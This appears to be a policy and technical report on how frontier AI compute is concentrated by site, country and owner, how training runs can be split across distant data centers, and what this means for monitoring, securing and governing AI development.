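# Where frontier AI compute will concentrate, and what that means for oversight

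## Frontier compute and where it is today

Frontier compute means the AI chips that can train the most capable models of their time, together with the power supply and networks needed to run them. Each chip is physically located in some country and has an owner. Most are in the United States, and five companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of chips, data centers and models. The total stock is growing so fast that a map of frontier compute is out of date within months, and where new chips go will soon matter more than where existing ones are.

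The location and ownership of compute both affect oversight. The number of sites determines how many buildings inspectors have to visit and how many entrances security teams have to guard. A government can give orders to a company only if the company or its hardware is within the government's reach. Compute can become more dispersed in location while staying concentrated in ownership, or the reverse, so saying that it is "concentrating" or "dispersing" means little without specifying which.

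### What a training run needs

Training a model means finding good values for its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Software feeds in a batch of data, measures the error in the model's output, calculates how to change each weight to reduce that error, updates the weights, and repeats the process with the next batch. From here on, a "training run" means one continuous effort of this kind to produce a model or substantially improve one. This includes later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and its scores are used to adjust the weights. A big run takes weeks or months.

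AI chips are processors designed to do simple arithmetic on enormous quantities of numbers in parallel. The main families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Each uses high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive, because the arithmetic units sit idle when data doesn't reach them quickly enough.

The chips need a lot of power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a draw of around 1,000 watts for a single chip at full load. That is about what a microwave oven uses, but the chips run continuously. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so a large site needs industrial-scale cooling. The chips also need a network. Each one handles part of the work and has to swap results with the others before the next round of the loop can start, so one slow link can hold up tens of thousands of chips. The next section covers how far apart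 the chips can be before communication becomes too slow, a limit that is surprisingly flexible.

Running a finished model, called inference, has looser requirements than training it. Each request goes to one copy of the model on a modest group of chips. The copies don't need to communicate with each other, so a developer can put them wherever there is power and a decent network connection. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, while deployment may involve many copies running at once. Serving users can therefore take a huge amount of computing in total, even though no single request does.

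The same hardware can both train AI models and run them. A data center full of AI chips may train a new model this month and answer chatbot queries the next, or do both at once in different halls. An outsider who counts the chips can therefore estimate only the maximum amount of training that could happen there, and the actual amount may be much lower.

### Three units

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or addition. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

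As of July 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that developers use for training. At that peak, one H100 would need roughly 8,000 years to complete the run. A hundred thousand of them would need 29 days at peak, or about three months at a third of peak, which is closer to what real clusters achieve.

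Different AI chips can be counted together in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one H100. The total for any other chip is the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of its rated peak performance to the H100's. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s make 2.3 million H100e. The unit is convenient but a little crude, because it uses peak specifications for one kind of arithmetic and ignores memory and chip-to-chip communication, which matter a lot for inference. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit arithmetic, which shows how much these factors matter. A map in H100e is therefore a reasonable guide to who could train models, but is less reliable for showing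 who can serve users.

IT power is the electrical capacity that serves the computers at a site, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the factors for converting chip power to IT power and total facility power. For example, 100,000 chips at 1,000 watts each draw 100 megawatts (MW). Other server parts and networking raise that by a factor of about 1.74, so the IT power is 174 MW. Cooling and losses add another 20 to 40 percent, so the whole facility needs 209 to 244 MW. Press reports often use these three figures interchangeably, so two accounts of the same data center can differ by a factor of two.

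Even careful estimates of a site's IT power are rough. Checks by Epoch AI suggest that they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

### Four levels and one index

Compute can concentrate by site, region, country or owner. A site is one or more data center buildings that share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometers of each other. A region is a state or metropolitan area within a country. A chip's country is where it is physically located, and its owner is the company that holds it.

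The Herfindahl index turns "concentrated" into a number. Economists use it to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. Give every holder its share *s* of the total, square the shares, and add them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 1 if one holder has everything, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten holders have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares more weight. The reciprocal, 1/H, is easier to picture because it is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index.

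The five largest sites in the list that Epoch AI published in late November 2026 make a convenient exercise.

| Site | Owner | Thousand H100e | IT power (MW) | Share of the five (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,475 | 1,246 | 30.4% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019 | 824 | 21.0% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818 | 1,037 | 16.9% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770 | 676 | 15.9% |
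| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769 | 636 | 15.9% |

The five add up to 4,851 thousand H100e. Squaring the shares gives 0.0925 + 0.0441 + 0.0284 + 0.0252 + 0.0251, or about 0.215, and 1/0.215 is about 4.6. Five real sites, in other words, behave like 4.6 equal ones. (The table also shows why the choice of unit matters. New Carlisle comes second by power and third by compute, because Amazon's Trainium chips deliver about a third less rated arithmetic per megawatt than the hardware at the other four.)

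The figure of 4.6 reveals almost nothing about how concentrated compute is worldwide. The index for five holders can never fall below 0.2, so a value of 0.215 shows only that the five largest sites are fairly similar in size. Any top-five list, in any industry, would look "highly concentrated" by this measure. Comparing the five sites with everything else requires the world total.

The data still set a minimum for the equivalent number of equal-sized sites worldwide. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the stock has grown a good deal since. A very conservative calculation keeps the total at 20 million. No site outside the top five can be larger than the fifth, which has 769 thousand H100e, so compute would be most concentrated if all the remaining chips were in sites of that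 size. The worldwide index would then be 0.042, which corresponds to about 24 equal sites. With a total of 50 million, plausible for late 2026 if the stock has kept growing about threefold a year, the minimum rises to about 63. The true number must be higher still, since many AI chips are in much smaller sites. All this assumes that the list includes every giant site.

### Country, region and owner

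At the country level, AI compute is concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production figures, that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent is spread across all other countries. These shares give a concentration index between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on how the 18 percent is divided, which is equivalent to compute being split evenly among fewer than two countries.

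*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives older figures that still circulate, about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. These are shares of a list of some 500 large systems, compiled from company announcements and other public sources, which the paper estimates captured only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. The newer figures, 72 and 10 percent, are shares of chips that crossed borders or left domestic factories. This change of method could easily account for differences of three and five points, so they don't show that either country has lost ground. Both methods put the United States first and give each country a share of roughly similar size.

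China's share also depends on what is counted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 percent of the 20 million worldwide. The estimate includes computing that Chinese companies rent from data centers abroad, so some of the chips are outside China. Smuggling past US export controls makes the count more uncertain.

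A chip's location also doesn't determine which government controls it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the activities of companies headquartered in a country from the activities that take place on its territory. In their map of 137 elements of the AI supply chain, Switzerland has nine positions through companies headquartered there but only one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. They point out that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity is enough on its own to establish government control. The same applies to data centers, since American cloud companies often build them outside the United States.

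Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers worldwide, the most of any US state. Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. These counts give a 50 MW building the same weight as Colossus 2, so Tennessee is not among the top five states even though a single site in Memphis accounts for about 8 percent of all the IT power in the list. The five largest sites worldwide are all in the United States, each in a different state.

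AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by site, but less than by country. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Both figures come from one dataset and one method, so this rise is more believable than the apparent shift between countries, although the dataset doesn't cover every owner. Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs of its own design, according to Epoch AI. Meta has roughly a tenth.

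Those shares imply a minimum value for the index. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle split their combined 36 percent or so evenly, the five hyperscalers alone contribute 0.116, and any uneven split or additional owner raises the index. Ownership is therefore as concentrated as it would be with fewer than nine equal-sized owners.

| Level | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|
| Site | below 0.042 | more than 24 |
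| Region | only site counts available | unknown |
| Country | 0.53 to 0.56 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Owner | above 0.116 | fewer than 9 |

The largest owners of compute also don't necessarily have the largest sites. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else, but has no site in the top five. The largest site belongs to SpaceX, which is not a hyperscaler. Part of this mismatch may arise because the site list omits most data centers that opened before 2024.

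Companies became dominant fairly recently. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which had 27,648 chips and was housed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government lab. By March 2025 it was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips. Over those years, companies' share of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' list rose from 40 to 80 percent.

### Who owns and who uses

Companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a newer cloud company specializing in AI), and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The ownership figures count all of that rented hardware under the cloud providers.

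OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e, or 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute. A developer's compute supplier may also be its competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct rival now owned by SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. Google supplies chips to Anthropic while developing its own frontier models.

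Hyperscalers use much of their hardware for other things. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and sells Google's own models to businesses. Meta also uses its chips to select the advertisements and posts that people see. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably had access to less than half the world total at the end of 2025. This estimate is more tentative than the ownership data because Epoch has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips internally.

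More than half of the world's AI compute was therefore used for something other than frontier work, and a developer with enough money could have rented a good part of it. This reserve is probably shrinking, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the world as a whole. If the two held 20 percent of the world's AI compute and their compute grew a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years. Use could then become much more concentrated while the list of owners hardly changed, and a regulator watching only the owners would miss it.

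The term "owner" can be ambiguous. Outside investors or a building's developer may hold part of a data center through a joint venture, and the chips may serve as collateral for a loan. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that non-US governments support to further national interests. These projects made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, appear to own most of them.

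### What the data miss

All of these maps are incomplete, the site map most of all. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. By December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is so wide that nobody outside the industry can say with confidence whether the best public list of AI data centers contains a third of the world's AI compute or three-quarters of it.

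The list probably misses some kinds of sites more than others. Researchers find large sites more easily than small ones, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to significant compute. Sites are also easier to find where local governments put building and air-quality permits online, as many in the United States do. The list therefore leans toward big, new, American sites, and probably makes compute look more concentrated than it is at both the site and country levels. The country shares based on customs records avoid this particular bias, which is a good reason to prefer them. But customs records show where a server crossed a border, not which building it went to or who uses it.

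The data are thinnest for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared large AI clusters by country using data through July 2025. They treated the Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the few Chinese sites with a published estimate, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to a comparison Epoch AI published in November 2026. It is hard to say whether China has larger sites that outsiders have not found, but its national total, at 10 percent of the world's compute since 2022, would be large enough to include several.

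Even with a perfect analysis of a site, outsiders often cannot tell which AI company uses it, or how much of it that company uses, because the rental contracts are secret. For many oversight purposes, this is a bigger problem than not knowing about some sites, because the tenant does the training.

### Why oversight attaches to compute

Many proposals for regulating AI start with the chips rather than the data, the algorithms, the people or the finished models. Some governments already impose legal duties above a compute threshold, which is set as an amount of training FLOP or of chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, set out the standard case for regulating compute, based on four of its properties.

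Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips in a big data center that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. It is excludable because sellers can refuse to ship chips and operators can refuse access to them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are very easy to copy. It is quantifiable because one can multiply the number of chips by their specified performance. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon.

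Three of these properties look weaker when compared with the map than they do in theory. The 99 known sites are decent evidence that large data centers are hard to hide, but detecting a data center is very different from detecting a training run inside it. Excludability is stronger for possession than for use, because a customer who cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Compute is quantifiable for owners, who know exactly what they have, but outsiders who try to count it get a confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Regulators therefore benefit from quantifiability only if owners have to report.

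The supply chain is the sturdiest of the four because, unlike the others, it does not depend on where chips end up. Even if frontier compute were spread across fifty countries, every leading chip would still have passed through the same few factories. A government with influence over those factories can use it regardless of the finished data center's site, region or owner, but only before the chips ship.

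The 2024 paper also describes the limits of this approach. Better algorithms and hardware lower the cost of reaching a given capability, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Some narrow models could be dangerous even with very little compute. Controls give people a reason to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build a separate supply chain. A body with power over compute could also intrude on privacy, leak commercial secrets or concentrate power in its own hands, so the first guardrail the paper proposes is to exclude small-scale computing. Its authors disagree about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

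In this report, oversight means monitoring, securing and governing. Monitoring is finding out what compute exists, who uses it, and whether a training run of a given size is under way. Securing is protecting model weights, chips and buildings against theft, sabotage and unauthorized use. The weights matter most, because anyone who copies them has the model. Governing is deciding who may train what and on which conditions, and enforcing those decisions. Sastry and colleagues use the slightly different categories of visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility corresponds to monitoring, and the other two fall under governing. Securing is a separate task here because the number and location of sites affect it so directly.

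Colossus 1 shows how these tasks depend on different parties. The utility can see that the site draws power. SpaceX knows who rents the chips, and Anthropic knows what it runs on them, so monitoring requires information from at least two companies. Any weights Anthropic loads there are in a competitor's building, so both companies must cooperate to secure them. Governing is easier here because the site and both companies are American, which puts all three under one government's jurisdiction. If the same contract were for a site in Johor Bahru, where the site list also has an entry, Malaysia would have jurisdiction over the building and the United States over the companies.

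## How far apart the chips of one training run can be

The chips of one training run can be more than a thousand kilometers apart if dedicated fiber connects them. Spreading a run this far takes modestly more time and money. Developers still prefer a single site when they can find one with enough power, and network speed is only part of the reason.

### One training step

Pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is the hardest part of training to spread out. Many groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model, and software splits every batch of text among them. Each group runs its share through its copy and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows which way and how strongly to change that weight to reduce the error. Before the next batch, the groups exchange gradients, average them and all make the same update, so the copies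 stay identical.

In symbols, if M groups have equal shares and group m computes the gradient gₘ, every group changes its weights w by the rule

w(new) = w(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

where η is a small step size. Real optimizers also keep a memory of earlier gradients, but the communication is the same. No group can finish the sum until the last gradient arrives, and a single step can involve many millions of data transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

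This way of dividing the work, called data parallelism, takes one exchange per batch. But a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each group also has to split the model. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications among chips, and pipeline parallelism gives different chips different layers. In both, chips pass intermediate results back and forth throughout the step, so they need very fast links over short distances. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google split the model only inside "superpods" and used data parallelism between them. Each superpod had 4,096 chips, according to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI supercomputing. The chips in a superpod had to be close together, but the superpods could be in different data centers.

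Distance affects the exchange through latency and bandwidth. Latency is the delay before the first bit arrives. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of ordinary fiber, and spending more money hardly changes that. Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second, and a developer can increase it by laying more fiber.

Bandwidth is the first limit on training over the ordinary internet. A 10-gigabit business connection can carry the gradients of a model with 560 million weights in about a second, and frontier models are thousands of times bigger. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like China's DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years with plain data parallelism over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second.

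### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Dedicated fiber could let a single training run span several states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a design for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times the size of Grok 4, on 10 gigawatts (GW) of data centers. The 23 sites would stretch from Illinois to Georgia, each near an existing gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them. The model would have 72 trillion weights and train on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

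| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per update | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Latency | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Sending time | 72 trillion weights × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 192 milliseconds |
| Whole exchange | 24 + 192 | 216 milliseconds |
| Slowdown | 216 milliseconds ÷ 4.8 seconds | 4.5% |

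The arithmetic is right. A run that takes 100 days at one site would take at most 105 days on this network. The delay would probably be smaller, because a site can start sending gradients for the model's last layers while it is still computing the others.

Latency hardly limits how far apart the chips can be. With unlimited bandwidth and a 5 percent slowdown, the ring could be about 47,000 kilometers long, more than the circumference of the Earth. In 2024, Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer loop around the United States, with 110 milliseconds per exchange, and found that 240 million updates would fit in 300 days.

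Bandwidth is the demanding requirement. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Carrying that much data would take about 120 pairs of fibers, which would cost about $290 million to buy and bury over the whole route, plus $120 million for switches. Epoch puts the cost of building the data centers at about $90 billion, so the $410 million network would add less than half a percent. The $90 billion is consistent with Epoch's construction price of $12 million per megawatt of IT power. The 10 GW total includes cooling and losses, and dividing it by Epoch's overhead factor of 1.35 leaves 7.4 GW of IT power.

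The list leaves out transceivers, which could cost more than all the listed items combined. Every channel needs one at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back, and at 800 gigabits per second per channel the ring needs about 345,000. At an illustrative price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion and bring the network to about 2.4 percent of the construction cost. The network would still be under 1 percent of the total cost once the server racks, at another $150 billion, are included.

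The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a critical size they barely improve each update. Epoch extrapolates from experiments in which the critical size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek v3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the 10 GW run would need an update every 0.27 seconds, and adding a 0.22-second wait to each update would stretch the run from 100 days to about 180. If DeepSeek's batch grew by the square-root rule, it would reach about 730 million tokens, and the slowdown would be only 7 percent. The design therefore depends on the rule holding for 135 times as much data as DeepSeek used.

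### Multi-site runs so far

In multi-site training, a single developer trains one model across several distant sites, usually connected by dedicated fiber. Public accounts are often vague about how far apart the sites are.

Google has the longest record of training single models across data centers. It trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on superpods in several data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with newer pods of 8,960 chips each, in a run that hardware failures interrupted several times an hour. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the chips still spent 93 percent of the time on useful training, compared with 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. The chips and the scale both changed between the two runs, so the four-point drop doesn't measure the effect of distance.

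"Several data centers" can also mean several neighboring buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 needed between 2 and 20 pods and suspects that they were in two to four nearby buildings, possibly all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, the best-documented multi-building run took place on a campus that appears as a single site on the site maps.

By 2026 Google was openly planning for longer distances. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, explain that moving data over fiber is far easier than moving electrical power, so Google spreads AI work across campuses to get around any one campus's power limit. Google Cloud advertises the capacity to connect 134,000 of its newest TPUs on one network inside a data center, and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster, but it doesn't tie these figures to a particular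 model.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than was available in one cluster. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes him as saying "we had to go to multicluster training", but the quotation doesn't give the distance between the clusters. Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI paper on power stabilization that places the machines for such jobs in one data center or in "multiple datacenters in the same grid", which suggests fairly short distances.

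OpenAI then went back to a single large site. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas. In March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI was using the first Abilene site to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. The tracking page *GPT 6* links this remark to GPT-6. OpenAI seems to have used multi-cluster training because of a shortage that eased once Abilene was big enough.

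Nvidia provides the clearest evidence about distance. According to Epoch AI, the company tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025. Later that year, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced networking products for running jobs across several data centers, which Nvidia calls "scale-across".

Microsoft has gone furthest in building for such jobs. It announced in *Infinite scale* (2025) that its new Fairwater site in Atlanta was connected to the first, in Wisconsin, and to older AI supercomputers. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the two Fairwater sites roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year for this network, which a Microsoft executive rated at up to 400 terabits per second. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs,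 a general manager at the company, described "a network of sites supporting that one job".

The link between Wisconsin and Atlanta is fast enough to train a large current model in lockstep across both sites. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights, so its gradients at 16 bits each come to 32 terabits. If the full 400 terabits per second were available, exchanging them would take 80 milliseconds, plus about 11 for the round trip. That is a small delay in a training step of several seconds. There is still no evidence that anyone has trained a named frontier model across the two sites.

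The pair also offers less extra compute than its publicity suggests. The Wisconsin site was operating with 446,000 H100e and 369 MW of IT power in 2026, according to Epoch AI. With Atlanta's 769,000, the pair had about 1.2 million H100e, which is more than Abilene has but less than Colossus 2 has on one site. Epoch projects that Wisconsin alone will have 4.5 million H100e by the second quarter of 2028, but there would be less reason to link a site that large to another.

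### Work that needs less communication

All these calculations assume pretraining in lockstep, which is the worst case. Frontier developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are much easier to spread out.

In reinforcement learning, the model's practice attempts are ordinary inference, so many copies can produce them separately. Each copy sends text and scores to a training cluster and occasionally receives new weights. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 80 seconds. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copies keep working while new weights arrive, using a version that is often two to five updates old.

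Only the training cluster exchanges gradients, and it can be the smaller part of the system. More than 800 scattered machines took part when the start-up Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI reports that the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Generating synthetic data is even less demanding, because a model can write the text anywhere and at any time before another model learns from it.

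Pretraining can also get by with less communication if the groups synchronize less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Every group, or island, starts from the same weights and trains alone for H steps. It then reports the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it ended with. The average difference,

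Δ = (1/M) × [(w_start − w₁) + (w_start − w₂) + … + (w_start − w_M)]

serves as a kind of gradient for one large shared update, and the islands start again from the result. With H at 500, they communicate 500 times less often.

DiLoCo makes learning somewhat less efficient, because the islands' copies of the model diverge between updates. In experiments that Epoch cites, going from one island to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 islands, the same result would take six times as much compute. DiLoCo is therefore much better suited to joining eight large data centers than thousands of small ones.

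A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments at different times while training continues, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the islands no longer wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever islands are ready, gives more weight to islands that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A slow or broken island misses that round and catches up later.

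*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can supply. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. Average benchmark scores were nearly equal, at 64.1 percent with the new method and 64.4 percent with the old one.

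These experiments are small by frontier standards. The paper's main failure tests used a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, some 17,000 times less than Grok 4. Douillard and colleagues found that the method improved relative to data parallelism as models grew, up to 9 billion weights. That is encouraging, but it would be rash to assume that the trend continues across four more orders of magnitude of compute. Other variants are at an even earlier stage. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, for example, has results for models of up to about a billion weights.

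### Training over the ordinary internet

If islands need only a few gigabits per second, they may not all need to be run by the same developer. In internet-wide training, many separate parties contribute chips to a single run and connect them over the ordinary internet. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have all trained models this way.

According to Epoch AI in December 2025, the largest pretraining runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. INTELLECT-1, which trained 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, was at the lower end. Training Grok 4 took about 800 times as much compute as the top of that range. A bigger run, for Covenant AI's model with 72 billion weights, was still under way at the time.

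Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the Fairwater Atlanta data center could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4's run probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Atlanta could match the compute of the largest internet-wide run of 2025 in about an hour.

Epoch estimates, though, that internet-wide runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with roughly fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet-wide training would catch up around the middle of 2031, but Epoch doesn't expect the faster trend to last that long. It thinks gathering enough chips is now a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to compress and delay communication.

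Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training used. The Bitcoin network, a more generous comparison, runs on machines that cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data center capacity, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch concludes that networks for internet-wide training could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

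The range is wide because the answer depends on whether contributors are paid. Folding@home used computing time donated by volunteers, whereas Bitcoin pays its miners. An internet-wide project that paid competitive rates could attract a lot of hardware, but anyone with billions of dollars to spend on training would get more for the money in a proper data center. Epoch's conclusion is therefore fairly convincing for frontier models. It is less reassuring about models a few years behind the frontier, because internet-wide runs may well be able to train them, and rules that apply only to large data centers wouldn't cover those runs.

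### Why developers still want large sites

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses wherever they can get the power, even though its own calculation shows that multi-site training is affordable. Long links add points of failure, and using several sites makes it harder to schedule the work, save its progress and obtain permits across several states. A single campus can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need too much communication to work that way, and nobody knows whether the next important method will be one of those.

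The reliability argument is weaker than it looks. In a lockstep run, one failure can stop every chip, and failures become more frequent as chips are added. Douillard and colleagues simulated this, assuming each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds on average. The figures below show the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
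|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep, fixed set of chips | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Lockstep, continuing on fewer chips after a failure | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight decoupled islands | 98% | 88% | 80% |

The fairer comparison is between 88 percent and 58 percent, rather than the 27 percent in Google's announcement, because Google's own lockstep runs already continue on fewer chips after a failure. The remaining 30-point gap is still large, and at this scale a run that waits for every chip is more fragile than one that doesn't.

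The gain comes from letting the islands run independently, so a developer could get it with all eight on one campus. Lockstep training is also becoming more robust. OpenAI and its partners developed a network protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around failures within microseconds. It runs at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. During one recent frontier run, OpenAI rebooted four major switches without coordinating with the training team. The industry newsletter Data Center Richness expects distributed compute to supplement the biggest clusters, not replace them, which fits what developers have done so far.

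Limited power at a single site could force developers to split a training run across several. Epoch expects single sites for training runs that need up to about 1 GW. Above 10 GW, it expects developers to link several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. It gives no clear prediction for the range in between. Colossus 2 is already in that range, with more than 1.2 GW of IT power, and Fairwater Wisconsin is on course for 2.3 GW in 2028. Delays in connecting to the grid may determine where in that range developers start to split their runs.

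### Site, region, country and owner

The network requires chips to be on the same site only within blocks of several thousand, the groups that split a model among themselves. A frontier run contains many such blocks. Putting them all on one site is convenient, but separating them by 1,000 kilometers of fiber slows training only slightly.

The choice of region matters even less for communication between chips. Over dedicated fiber, placing sites at opposite ends of the eastern United States instead of in neighboring counties adds milliseconds to a training step that lasts seconds. If frontier compute concentrates in a few regions, the need for a training run's chips to communicate is a poor explanation.

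National borders don't affect latency, but undersea cables limit the bandwidth between continents. The gradients of Epoch's 72-trillion-weight model would take almost six seconds to cross the MAREA cable, longer than the training step. Those of a 2-trillion-weight model would take 0.16 seconds if the developer had the entire cable. Lockstep runs across an ocean are therefore possible for models of today's size but impractical for much larger ones, unless someone lays far more cable. Methods like DiLoCo would remove most of that obstacle if they work at frontier scale.

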